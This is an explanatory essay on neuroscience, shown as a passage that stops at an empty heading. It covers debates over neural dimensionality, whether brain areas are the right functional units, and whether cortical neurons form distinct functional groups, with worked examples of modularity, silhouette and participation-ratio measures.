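Since the early 2000s, many researchers have reported that a few dimensions account for most of the activity in a brain area, while others have found that they need nearly all of them. In the essay *Dimensionality*, Perich (2026) argues that these findings probably don't conflict, because "dimensionality" has at least three meanings. Ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. Embedding dimensionality is the number of straight axes the activity occupies, which principal component analysis measures. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface the activity follows, which may be curved. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane is embedded in three dimensions, but it still takes only two numbers to specify a position on the paper.

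All three figures can be correct for the same recording. Perich describes neurons that help rats keep track of where they are. The activity of more than 100 such cells occupied about six linear dimensions, and within those six it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, which has two dimensions.

The number of conditions also limits the dimensionality that an experiment can measure. Rigotti and colleagues found 24 dimensions, the most that 24 conditions allow but only about a tenth of the 237 that the neurons would allow. A monkey that makes the same few movements all day will produce low-dimensional activity even if its brain is capable of much higher-dimensional activity. Calling dimensionality "high" is therefore meaningful only if the researcher says whether the comparison is with the number of conditions, the number of neurons or a population of purely selective cells.

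Methods can disagree about the dimensionality of the same data because a dimension can account for little variance and still be useful. With the three neurons *a*, *b* and *ab*/2, the first two principal components capture more than 97 percent of the variance across the four conditions. A researcher who ignored the rest would call the code two-dimensional, but a readout needs the remaining 2.5 percent to compute exclusive-or. How useful such a small dimension is to a real neuron depends on the noise along it. Mante and colleagues chose the few directions that best reflected the task variables, while Rigotti and colleagues counted every grouping of conditions that could be decoded despite the noise. It is therefore not surprising that one population looks simple and the other complex.

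A brain area may also use both formats, one after the other. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers precisely, in combination with details such as their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional subspace that was the same for all the numbers, and a decoder could read the decision for pairs of numbers it had not been trained on.

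## The case against brain areas as the basic units

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers choose a named piece of cortex, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the fusiform gyrus, and record from it or scan it to find out what it does. Many of the names and borders go back to a 1909 map by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the cortex into numbered areas by cytoarchitecture, the arrangement of cells visible under a microscope. Some neuroscientists now think that areas are the wrong units for explaining the mind. Moderate critics regard an area as one useful unit among several, while radical critics assign mental functions only to large, changing networks.

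### Pessoa's argument from emergence

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa holds one of the more radical views. His post *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (The Brains Blog, 2023) starts from the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of a "near-decomposable" system, in which interactions inside each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. An engineer can test a car's engine on a bench because it behaves there much as it does in the car. Pessoa thinks that studies of brain damage, recordings from single areas and fMRI research mostly treat the brain as near-decomposable.

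Pessoa (2023), in *The Entangled Brain*, gives three reasons to doubt that the brain is near-decomposable. Anatomical connections join its parts in a huge number of combinations, distant parts coordinate their activity, and its functional units are circuits and networks. He describes brain parts that "dynamically assemble into coalitions" and do their job jointly (quoted in *Brain Disorders in Entangled Brains*, Psychiatry at the Margins). On this view, a function emerges from the interaction between parts and belongs to no single one, and an area's function changes when it joins a different coalition. Since coalitions can change quickly, a map of fixed networks would be incomplete too.

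Parts can depend heavily on each other and still have stable functions. Starting a car takes the whole car, including the battery and the fuel pump, but the battery's own contribution is always to supply current. Strong interaction between brain areas is therefore evidence against the view that a single area performs a whole mental function by itself, but few neuroscientists hold that view. To show that areas have no stable functions, Pessoa needs evidence that an area's own contribution changes when the areas it interacts with change.

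### One area, many tasks

Some of that evidence may come from neural reuse, an idea associated with the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson. According to his "massive redeployment" hypothesis, evolution repeatedly gives existing circuits new uses while they keep their old ones. *The tip of the iceberg* (Noble, Curtiss and colleagues, 2024) concludes from several studies and meta-analyses that a brain area is more likely to take part in several kinds of mental activity than in one.

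The hypothesis also predicts that older functions will be easier to localize than newer ones, because a newer function can draw on more existing circuits. Language fits the hypothesis only partly. Its network is spread over two lobes, as the hypothesis would suggest for a recent function, but the network does little besides language.

The hippocampus looks like a better example of reuse. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) list more than twenty functions that researchers have assigned to it, including episodic memory, spatial navigation, novelty detection, imagining scenes and creative thinking. They distinguish the behaviours a region contributes to from the operation it carries out, and suggest that a region may still have a specialty because one operation may serve many behaviours, depending on where its inputs come from and where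 its outputs go. For instance, a circuit that compares two signals could detect a new object if one signal came from memory, or a clumsy movement if one came from a movement plan.

This makes reuse compatible with specialization. But Genon and colleagues say that nobody observes the core operation directly, and a theorist can always suppose that one exists. The proposal can be tested only if someone specifies the operation and names tasks that should not engage the region.

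### Three assumptions about mind and brain

Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, ask neuroscientists to drop three assumptions:

- Localization: all instances of a psychological category, such as fear, come from one dedicated set of neurons.
- One-to-one mapping: that set of neurons produces this category and no other, in all people and situations.
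- Independence: researchers can study the set without considering the rest of the brain, the body or the surroundings.

They propose instead that the whole brain contributes to each mental event, that many different patterns of activity can produce the same kind of event, and that these patterns consist of many weak, interacting signals.

Their most striking evidence against localization comes from a study in which people distinguished letters from numbers in a scanner. After 25 trials, activity had risen significantly in about 20 percent of the brain's voxels, mostly in the primary visual cortex. After 500 trials the figure was about 72 percent, and it reached 96 percent when the researchers stopped assuming that the blood signal rises and falls in the same way everywhere. Westlin and colleagues conclude that the isolated spots on a typical brain map are partly a result of too little data.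 In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) similarly found, using data from 1,000 people who performed seven tasks, that popular methods for pinpointing activity missed many more true effects than simple methods that analyze the brain more broadly.

These results are a good reason not to treat the blank parts of a brain map as inactive. They are weaker evidence against specialization, which is a claim about how much a region's response differs between tasks. A voxel that responds slightly to letters may respond just as much to anything that keeps a person alert, and with enough trials even a tiny response becomes statistically significant. Westlin and colleagues leave open whether all the activity they describe supports behaviour.

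An experiment with blindfolds provides stronger evidence because it disrupted brain activity. After people with normal sight had worn a blindfold for a prolonged period, touch activated their visual cortex more than it did in people who had not worn one. Disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic stimulation then made the blindfolded group worse at telling Braille characters apart, but did not impair the comparison group. A visual area can therefore begin to contribute to touch in an adult, although the comparison group's result suggests that the visual cortex normally contributes little to this task.

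Westlin and colleagues argue against one-to-one mapping by citing people with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that many researchers link to fear. A patient known as S.M., who has no working amygdala on either side, has trouble feeling fear and recognizing it in posed faces, but can do both under some conditions. In a pair of identical twins with almost complete amygdala damage, only one has these difficulties. When different mechanisms produce the same result, as here, biologists call it degeneracy. These cases are strong evidence that no single place in the brain is necessary for fear, but the brain could still have two or more specialized routes to it.

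The evidence against the independence of brain areas includes a study of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Similar activity there contributed to attention or to memory, depending on which other regions were active in step with it. This could be because the area's function changed with its coalition of regions, as Pessoa would expect. Genon and colleagues could equally say that the area performed one operation and sent the result to different places.

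Noble and colleagues, who include Pessoa, build on such findings to call for "anti-localizationism" across human neuroscience. They recommend models that include many brain regions at once, as well as bodily and social influences that researchers usually remove from their data. They also describe a cycle in which researchers use localizing methods to pick out a region, target that region in later studies, and confirm its importance with the same methods.

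Their position is less extreme than its name suggests. They reject the idea that all parts of the brain are interchangeable, credit localizing methods with essential insights into movement and language, and expect specialized circuits for sensory and automatic processes. They also accept that a region may be regularly associated with a function, but deny that this makes the region necessary for it. Many defenders of specialized regions claim little more than a strong, regular association, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how many functions have one.

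### Borders that do not line up

Another objection is that researchers cannot establish where one area ends and the next begins. If areas were the basic units of the cortex, different ways of drawing their borders should agree. A line where the cell structure changes should also be a line where the connections change, and neurons on either side should fire differently. Drawing on anatomy and electrophysiology, Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo (2026) argue in *Nature Neuroscience* that cell structure and connectivity, which supposedly determine what a piece of cortex does, seldom yield the same map.

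They also argue that areas are only one of several equally important kinds of organization. The others are larger than areas, smaller than them or run across them:

| Unit | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A piece of cortex with its own cell structure | Brodmann's area 4, the primary motor cortex |
| Gradient | A gradual change across the cortex, without a border | Increasingly complex responses along the ventral visual stream |
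| Layer | One of the sheets of cells stacked between the surface and the white matter | Layer 4, a main target of sensory input |
| Column | A narrow group of cells that runs through the layers | Cells in the visual cortex that prefer lines of the same tilt |
| Patch | A small piece of cortex with distinctive responses | A macaque face patch |
| Network | Separate places whose activity rises and falls together | The default mode network, which is active when people let their minds wander |

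Third, they argue that the evidence linking areas to cognitive functions is weaker than most neuroscientists suppose. Many functions seem to be widely distributed, and others follow gradients or networks that bear little relation to the borders of areas. A layer or patch of cortex can still be highly specialized, so this does not imply that the cortex is uniform. Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo want to end the special status of areas, and they finish with principles for research that does not depend on it.

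Borders drawn by different methods agree much better in some parts of the cortex than in others. *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles* compares divisions based on connections with divisions based on cell structure. These overlapped by about 80 percent in the primary motor and auditory cortex, but by only 51 to 59 percent in the primary cortex for touch. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* describes strong agreement in many of the areas examined by 2012, with exceptions such as the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal and frontal lobes.

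The evidence is mixed for areas further from the senses. Petrova (2026), in *New maps of brain activity challenge century-old anatomical boundaries*, describes recordings from thousands of neurons in mice, in which the prefrontal cortex was organized by the flow of information rather than by tissue structure. According to Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did*, neurons' firing at rest was a good predictor of their place in the hierarchy of information flow. But *Cytoarchitectonic parcellation and functional characterization of four new areas* reports four areas near the hippocampus that differ in cell structure and apparently also in their roles in spatial orientation and memory. "Seldom" may therefore be too strong for the cortex as a whole, but it is fair for the frontal lobes.

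One well-known map avoids the disagreement by combining the measures. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* describes how Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided each hemisphere into 180 areas, 97 of them new, by drawing borders where cortical thickness, myelin (the fatty insulation of nerve fibres), connectivity or function changed sharply. The combined map cannot show that each measure alone would have produced the same borders.

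Hayden (2022), in *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps*, argues that areas may seem more important than they are, and that they are both too large and too small to be the basic units. The central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, for example, is too large to be one unit because it contains subregions that differ from each other at least as much as neighbouring areas do. Areas are also too small, because some functions extend over many of them. Early theories of economic choice assigned evaluating options, comparing them and choosing one to separate regions, but most prefrontal regions turned out to take part in all three.

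Hayden's example of circular research is the work linking the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to conflict, such as competition between two possible responses. Scientists who study conflict record there because earlier studies found conflict signals. Those who study other subjects avoid the area to avoid arguments over whether their results are really about conflict. As a result, the literature makes the area look more specialized than it is. Hayden recommends starting with a function and asking how the brain carries it out, rather than starting with an area and asking what it does. Research on attention has taken this approach with some success.

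### What network scientists mean by modularity

Those who prefer networks often describe the brain as modular, in a sense that implies nothing about specialized functions. Network scientists represent the brain as a set of nodes, usually regions, and connections between them. A module in this sense is a group of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. The usual measure of how well a network divides into such groups is

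*Q* = Σ [*L*ᵢ/*m* − (*d*ᵢ/2*m*)²],

where the sum runs over the modules. Here *m* is the number of connections in the network, *L*ᵢ is the number inside module *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the total number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the module. The second is the share to expect if the connections were shuffled at random while every node kept the same number of them.

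Suppose there are six regions. A, B and C all connect to each other, D, E and F all connect to each other, and one further connection joins C to D. That makes seven connections, with three inside each triangle. A, B, E and F have two connections each, while C and D have three, so *d* is 7 for both triangles. If the triangles are the modules, then

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36.

Dividing the same network into the pairs AB, CD and EF gives a *Q* of only 0.08, and treating it as a single module gives 0. An algorithm that searches for the highest *Q* will therefore find the triangles.

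*Q* does not measure whether regions are specialized, because its formula contains no term for what a region does. If all six regions took part in reading, arithmetic and navigation, *Q* would still be 0.36. If instead each region had a single function of its own but was connected to every other region, no division would score above zero.

*Q* also cannot show that areas are the right units, because researchers must choose the nodes before they can calculate it, and they often take them from a map of areas. The borders of networks are hard to define too. Uddin (2023) describes a committee formed in 2020 because researchers had no standard names for the brain's large networks. Pessoa could reply that a fixed list is bound to fail for coalitions that shift, but anyone who wants to replace areas with networks still has to say how to identify a network.

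### In defence of stable parts

Several critics of Pessoa accept that the brain is a complex system. Druckmann and Rust agree that its functions emerge from interactions, but recommend defining each phenomenon clearly and then, in many cases, studying brain areas in relative isolation. In *Not Every Thing Must Go*, Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard (2023) welcome much revision of cognitive neuroscience but doubt his more radical proposals, such as replacing traditional psychological categories with functions defined by evolution.

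Wyble (2023), in *In Defense of Modular Thinking*, argues that neuroscientists should study both emergent networks and modules, since an account of networks alone would be incomplete. Wyble also thinks that modules with a fixed location in the brain have computational advantages. One plausible advantage is that a receiving area can learn to use a signal more easily if the sender keeps doing the same job, because nerve fibres run between fixed places.

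Another argument for stable parts from biology is that organisms became complex by compartmentalizing. Cells contain membranes and organelles, and bodies contain organs. Simon illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers, each of whom makes watches from 1,000 parts. One must assemble a whole watch without interruption, or it falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker completes about one attempt in 23,000, while the second completes a unit of ten about 90 percent of the time. Evolution also works by small steps, so it should favour stable parts too.

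This argument makes it likely that the brain has compartments of some kind, but the stable units could be patches, layers or columns just as well as areas. Like the evolutionary arguments for massive modularity, it also doesn't establish how far the parts can vary independently.

Kanwisher replied to Westlin and colleagues that localization is a hypothesis that scientists have tested, not an assumption. Her research supports this, because it tested the hypothesis by searching for images that excite the face area more than faces do. Westlin and colleagues say that studies designed to detect activity across the whole brain could still discover localization.

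The answer works less well for areas researchers take from an atlas. Brodmann's map doesn't include the face area. Kanwisher and colleagues found it by looking for a response to faces, which is close to the approach Hayden recommends. Hayden also uses face patches as evidence against areas, because they differ from the surrounding tissue and are smaller than areas. So Kanwisher and Hayden can both be right if the cortex has specialized regions and the traditional map shows few of them.

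### Chains of small patches

Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues had expected maps of brain function and cell structure to agree once scans improved, but detailed scans of individuals made the mismatch worse. Their April 2026 preprint, *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, analyses 161 hours of scans from 48 people, from newborns to adults, to find places whose activity rose and fell together while a person rested.

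Repeated scans of 27 people showed that small patches of cortex link up into chains. Each person had an average of 137 chains, with three or four patches in each. The average patch covered 176 square millimetres, about the area of a 13-millimetre square, and lay about 22 millimetres from others in its chain. Chains covered 63 percent of the frontal cortex but were largely absent from the primary sensory and motor areas. Most chains disappeared when data from different people's brains were averaged, which helps explain why earlier studies missed them.

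To test whether chains correspond to functions, the team compared them with activity during tasks. In seven of eight people, the connection between the likely fusiform face area and other face-selective patches was stronger than expected by chance. Other chains matched activity for objects, places and pain.

Gordon and colleagues then compared the chains with a map of 140 areas that differ in cell structure. An area contained 2.5 patches on average, often from different chains, and in 79 percent of chains no two patches lay in the same area. They propose that an area's cells suit it to one type of computation, which its patches apply to different subject matter. They compare this to a factory where an assembly line for plastic toys and another for plastic cutlery share machinery.

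Although the preprint states that chains, not areas, organize the cortex, this proposal gives areas an important job. The data also suggest that area borders matter, because in every person the patches fitted inside the areas better than inside a randomly rotated copy of the same map. About 65 percent of a typical patch lay within one area. A perfect fit was impossible because the team had no cell map of each person's own brain.

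The evidence for specialization is strongest where specialization was already known. The team has not shown what most prefrontal chains do, and patches that are active together might have the same function or merely receive the same input. The claim that each chain processes information in a set order rests partly on small delays in the scans. In one person scanned at high speed, these delays were significant in three of four prefrontal chains. Chains were absent in newborns, began to appear in the first year and were almost adult-like by age nine, so experience may well have contributed to any specialization they have.

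### No areas, or the wrong areas?

The chains show that one can reject the traditional areas without rejecting specialized parts. If anatomists have merely drawn the wrong areas, better units exist, and researchers should be able to find them in one set of data and confirm them in another. Two points inside a unit should respond more alike than two points equally far apart on opposite sides of its border. The distances must be equal because neighbouring voxels resemble each other in any scan, so even an arbitrary map will seem to fit. A unit should also respond most to the same things when the task changes or when it interacts with different regions, and silencing it should impair different abilities from silencing its neighbour.

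If the cortex has no such units, finer measurements will not find them. Borders that fit one set of tasks will shift when the tasks change, and no description of what a patch of cortex contributes will predict its role in a new situation. A gradient would be an intermediate result. It has no borders, but its two ends may have very different functions, so a point's location would still predict what it does.

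For faces and language, the evidence favours the view that traditional maps draw the wrong areas over the view that there are no areas. Localizers find regions in each person that those maps miss, and these regions respond consistently to new tests. The question is still open for the prefrontal cortex. Gordon and colleagues found the same chains of patches in separate portions of one person's scans, so the patches are at least stable at rest. A direct test would be to record neurons in two adjacent prefrontal patches from different chains during many tasks, and then silence each patch in turn.

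## Do neurons within an area fall into functional groups?

Specialized parts of the brain could be too small to see on a scan. Neurons with different functions may lie side by side, so an area with no obvious function could still consist of specialized groups. Many researchers who study mixed selectivity instead expect neurons to respond to combinations of things that vary continuously from cell to cell, without forming distinct groups. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated conference session on the question in 2023. One side cited cells in the visual cortex that fire for movement in a particular direction, and the other replied that these cells are exceptions.

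In face-selective human tissue, Quian Quiroga and colleagues found units that responded only to faces, only to places or to both. These could be three distinct kinds of cell, or a statistical threshold could have divided a continuous range of preferences into three. To tell which, researchers have to check for gaps in the distribution of preferences.

### The clustering test

Researchers start by giving each neuron a response profile, a list of numbers for how strongly each variable in a task affects its firing. Each profile is a point in a space with one dimension per variable, so a task with two variables, such as motion and colour, gives points on a plane. The population is categorical if the points form separate clumps and category-free if they form a single cloud.

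A standard algorithm called *k*-means looks for clumps. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The silhouette score then measures how compact and separate the resulting groups are. For one neuron, it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*),

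where *a* is the neuron's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its distance from the nearest other group. A neuron with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 0.75, while one on the border between two groups, with *a* and *b* equal, scores 0. The population's score is the average over its neurons.

A good silhouette score does not prove that groups exist, because *k*-means will divide any set of points. It can cut a single cigar-shaped cloud across the middle, for example, and each half will look reasonably compact. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each real population with many artificial ones drawn from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which has no gaps. The artificial populations match the real one in number of neurons, average profile and covariance, which determines how far the cloud extends in each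 direction. The result is a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real silhouette score exceeds the average artificial one. In the primary visual cortex of mice, *k*-means found five apparent groups of neurons, but three of them also appeared in an artificial population.

Whether neurons form groups is a different question from whether they are pure or mixed, and the answer depends less on which variables a researcher chooses. A researcher who described stimuli by the sum and the difference of motion and colour would call the earlier *m* + *c* and *m* − *c* neurons pure. But this change only rotates and rescales the axes, so neurons that formed two clumps before would still form two clumps.

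### The parietal cortex

The parietal cortex was an early test case because it contributes to many activities, including decisions, navigation and control of the eyes and hands, which could use separate neurons or share the same ones. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from parietal neurons in rats that judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and answered by choosing one of two ports. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, report that few of these neurons responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus. Most responded to a mix of the two, and Raposo and colleagues found no categories among these mixed responses. A linear decoder could still easily read the task variables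 from the whole population.

Vaccari and colleagues describe similar results from other animals. In mice that navigated to make a decision, parietal neurons did not fall into classes with uniform activity. They became active one after another, and this sequence carried information about the cue, the delay and the choice. In monkeys that reached for targets, neurons in the parietal area V6A did not form well-defined categories either.

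Results were less uniform in a human patient with tetraplegia, who has little or no control of the arms and legs. In *Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons while the patient imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder on the left or right side of the body. According to Vaccari and colleagues, different subpopulations of cells represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each subpopulation, information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted was randomly distributed. The same organization appeared when the patient controlled a brain-machine interface.

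This evidence comes from one person and one small part of the parietal cortex, but it shows how much the result can depend on the task. If the researchers had asked only for hand movements, they would probably have found a random mixture and missed the division between hand and shoulder. Raposo and colleagues' rats gave every answer by moving to a port, so that experiment was unlikely to reveal a division by body part.

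Not all kinds of mixing are most common in the parietal cortex, either. In the mouse navigation study mentioned earlier, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice ran through a virtual corridor whose walls were first black or white. After a short delay, one wall turned black and the other white, and the mice had to turn towards the colour they had seen at the start. They learned to choose correctly on about 90 percent of trials. The researchers considered three possibilities: separate groups of neurons for the remembered colour, the current walls and the choice; neurons that extensively combine these signals; and a hybrid of the two.

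To find out, they used calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects changes in fluorescence that accompany a neuron's activity. They found cells tuned to combinations of the remembered colour and the current walls across much of the back of the cortex, even in the primary visual cortex. These cells emerged as the mice learned the task. They were densest in the retrosplenial cortex and sparsest in the parietal cortex, whose front part had almost none. The parietal cortex may therefore combine some variables and not others. The experiment did not determine whether the combination cells form a distinct group.

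### Response types in the frontal cortex of rats

The best-known evidence for groups comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) trained rats on a task that required judgments about both stimuli and the value of rewards. They clustered the neurons by their responses, without choosing in advance which variables to look for, and found distinct groups. Each group's profile matched one variable in a simple model of how the rats chose, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that send their fibres to the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions, carried one of these variables, the overall value of the expected outcome.

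The finding about the striatum is important because it links a group's responses to its wiring. A population code can be useful however its signals are distributed, but a group of neurons that sends one kind of signal to one destination looks more like a component with a specific function. Researchers could also define the group by its anatomy and then check its responses, which avoids the risk of finding clusters in noise.

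*Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice* (Hocker, Brody and colleagues, 2021) supports these results. It reports five groups of neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats choosing between rewards. All five groups carried information about the rat's choice and about rewards on earlier trials, but only one carried information about earlier rewards just before the choice. The groups therefore differed in which signals they carried and when, and none encoded only one variable.

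Liam Paninski, a co-author of Posani and colleagues' study, told The Transmitter that studies reporting specialized neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. If the missed cells are those with intermediate profiles, the sample will show a gap between groups that doesn't exist in the brain. Shi and colleagues used Neuropixels probes in macaque face patches and found a much smaller share of face-selective cells than single electrodes had. The sampling problem is therefore real, but it does not easily explain why neurons that project to the striatum share a signal. The two sides also largely agree about statistics, since Posani and colleagues adapted their artificial populations from a test in Hirokawa and colleagues' paper.

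### Groups of mixed neurons

Mixed neurons form groups if many of them share the same mixture. Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, therefore separate the question of whether neurons are mixed from the question of whether they form groups. Some researchers assume that specialized neurons come in groups and mixed neurons do not. For example, Vaccari and colleagues say that mixed selectivity results in populations without cell categories.

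For example, a population could contain a thousand copies of the *m* + *c* neuron and a thousand of the *m* − *c* neuron. Every neuron would be mixed, but the response profiles would form two tight clumps, at (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the graph paper. If the neurons instead combined motion and colour in random proportions, the profiles would form one cloud. A linear readout could recover motion and colour separately from either population, so we can't tell the two populations apart by whether decoding succeeds.

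A population without categories can also be low-dimensional. Neurons that add up motion and colour in random proportions have no categories, but their responses all lie on a plane. Conversely, a brain area with many copies of each of the three neuron types in the earlier tone-and-picture example, with rates *a*, *b* and *ab*, would be perfectly categorical. It would also be as high-dimensional as the four conditions allow, so a linear readout could produce all 16 groupings of them.

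Finding clusters therefore shows that an area contains distinct types of neuron, but not that each type has a simple, easily named function. Hocker and colleagues' five groups are closer to groups of neurons with mixed selectivity than to groups of specialized neurons.

### A survey of the mouse cortex

The Raposo and Hirokawa teams studied different brain areas with different tasks, and either difference could explain why only one team found groups. Posani and colleagues compared many areas during a single task, using Neuropixels recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that trained mice in the same way. Their 2024 preprint covers 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions. The version that *Nature* published on 15 July 2026 covers more than 14,000 neurons from about 180 recording sessions, according to the essay *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*.

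In the task, an image appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials, the image appears on the left 80 percent of the time, and in others on the right 80 percent of the time, so the mouse can learn which side to expect. The researchers described each trial by eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, whether it earned the reward, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue.

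Posani and colleagues then fitted a regression model that predicted each neuron's firing from these variables over one second, beginning just before the image appeared. They added up each variable's effect on the neuron over that second, which gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. They left out neurons whose activity the model did not predict well enough, and tested only regions with at least 50 neurons remaining, about half of the 43.

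Only three regions, all of them in primary sensory cortex, had significantly clearer groups than the artificial populations: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary touch cortex that represents the forelimb. The other parts of the primary touch cortex that the researchers tested did not. Even in these three regions, the groups were not well separated.

The researchers also ranked the regions from sensory to cognitive, using a hierarchy that other scientists had derived from the connections between regions. Clustering was weaker in more cognitive regions, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's rank and its *z*-score. The correlation was almost the same, at −0.62, when they replaced the model's profiles with each neuron's average firing in 16 combinations of conditions. The second analysis is useful because a regression model can describe only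 the effects its variables allow for.

In the primary visual cortex, the variables that contributed most to the clusters were block type, whisker movements, image contrast and the mouse's choice. In the auditory cortex, they were whisker movements and reward. It would therefore be misleading to call the groups in sensory areas specialists in sight, sound and touch. Many seem to be of the kind that Kaufman and colleagues describe, whose members share a mixture of variables. Posani and colleagues suggest that primary sensory areas inherit the groups from separate streams of input, which later areas then blend. This fits the finding that the groups weaken along the hierarchy, but the team did not trace the inputs to test it.

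### Differences between regions

The result changed when the researchers analysed several regions together. They left out the three regions that already had groups and pooled neurons from the other regions into four larger sets. Groups appeared in two of the four sets, most clearly in the one for touch and movement, where the silhouette score was about seven standard deviations above chance. No groups appeared in the pooled prefrontal regions. When the researchers combined neurons from all the remaining regions, the groups were again significant.

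This can happen because each region may have a single cloud of profiles, centred in a different place. Suppose neurons in one region respond, on average, strongly to the wheel and weakly to the image, and those in another do the reverse. Neither region's cloud has a gap, but a plot of both regions together shows two clouds. Pooling also makes a population larger, which lets the test detect weaker structure, so the *z*-scores of pools and single regions are not directly comparable. However, regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average profiles (a correlation of 0.45), so the differences between regions are not a by-product of pooling.

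Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a Columbia University press release, reports that the researchers could tell from a neuron's responses, "with surprising accuracy", which larger part of the cortex it belonged to. Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, in which districts clearly lean one way or another but each contains a mixture.

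The survey therefore supports specialization between regions but is evidence against it among the neurons within a region. A region can have its own balance of responses, which is enough for a scanner to detect a preference, without containing distinct types of neuron. Stefano Fusi, who led the study with Paninski, told the Zuckerman Institute that specialized neurons exist but "they are the exceptions". The evidence supports this for the variables in this task, though the clustering test measures gaps between neurons' response profiles and does not count how many neurons respond to only one variable.

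Primates show signs of a similar pattern. Posani and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human and monkey visual and auditory systems by Khosla, Kanwisher and others. When the researchers looked at large stretches of cortex, they found that certain response profiles recurred across individuals. A preliminary analysis inside category-selective visual regions did not find this structure, but it may have missed finer groups because each fMRI voxel averages the activity of many neurons.

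### Dimensionality and separability

Since diverse responses can make it easier for a linear readout to support many tasks, Posani and colleagues also measured how the regions represented 16 conditions. These were all combinations of the image's side, its contrast (low or high), the type of block and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers. One of their measures was the participation ratio,

PR = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² ÷ (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …),

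where each *λ* is the variance of the responses along one principal component. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, PR is 5. If one direction has 90 percent of the variance and another has 10 percent, PR is only about 1.2.

The participation ratio rose from the sensory to the cognitive end of the hierarchy (a correlation of 0.75) and was lower in regions with clearer groups. There is a mathematical reason to expect the second result. If a population consists of three groups of identical neurons, it is in effect three large neurons, and its activity cannot span more than three dimensions. For groups at random positions, Posani and colleagues derived the highest participation ratio to expect,

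PRₘₐₓ = *Mk*(1 + *σ*²)² ÷ [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²],

where *M* is the number of conditions, *k* is the number of groups and *σ* is the spread within each group relative to the spread between their centres. With 16 conditions and three groups of identical neurons (*σ* = 0), the limit is 2.4. If the neurons in each group vary as much as the centres do (*σ* = 1), it rises to 6.6. Diversity within groups can therefore make up for having few of them. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured values across regions (0.72) and were about the right size.

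The second measure was separability, the share of possible two-way divisions of the conditions that a linear decoder can make. The researchers first merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart from a region's activity. This left as few as 5 distinct conditions in one part of the touch cortex and all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. They then split each region's remaining conditions into two sets in 200 random ways, and counted a split as separable if a decoder reached 65 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. In almost every region, about 90 percent or more of the splits were separable.

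Regions can all have high separability and still differ in flexibility. There are only 3 ways to divide four conditions into equal halves, but 6,435 ways to divide 16. A region that distinguishes few conditions can therefore score near the maximum while supporting far fewer responses than one that distinguishes them all. The 65 percent standard is also fairly lenient.

High separability is also weak evidence that the brain has organized itself to achieve it. Posani and colleagues point out that random nonlinear connections already produce high-dimensional activity, so a network may start out with it and need learning mainly to generalize and resist noise. The later version's title aptly replaces the preprint's "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable", since the earlier phrase is hard to reconcile with participation ratios that mostly lay between 2 and 6 for 16 conditions. In a talk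 about the later version, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) describes every region's separability as maximal only in relation to the information that the region encodes.

### The opposite trend in monkeys

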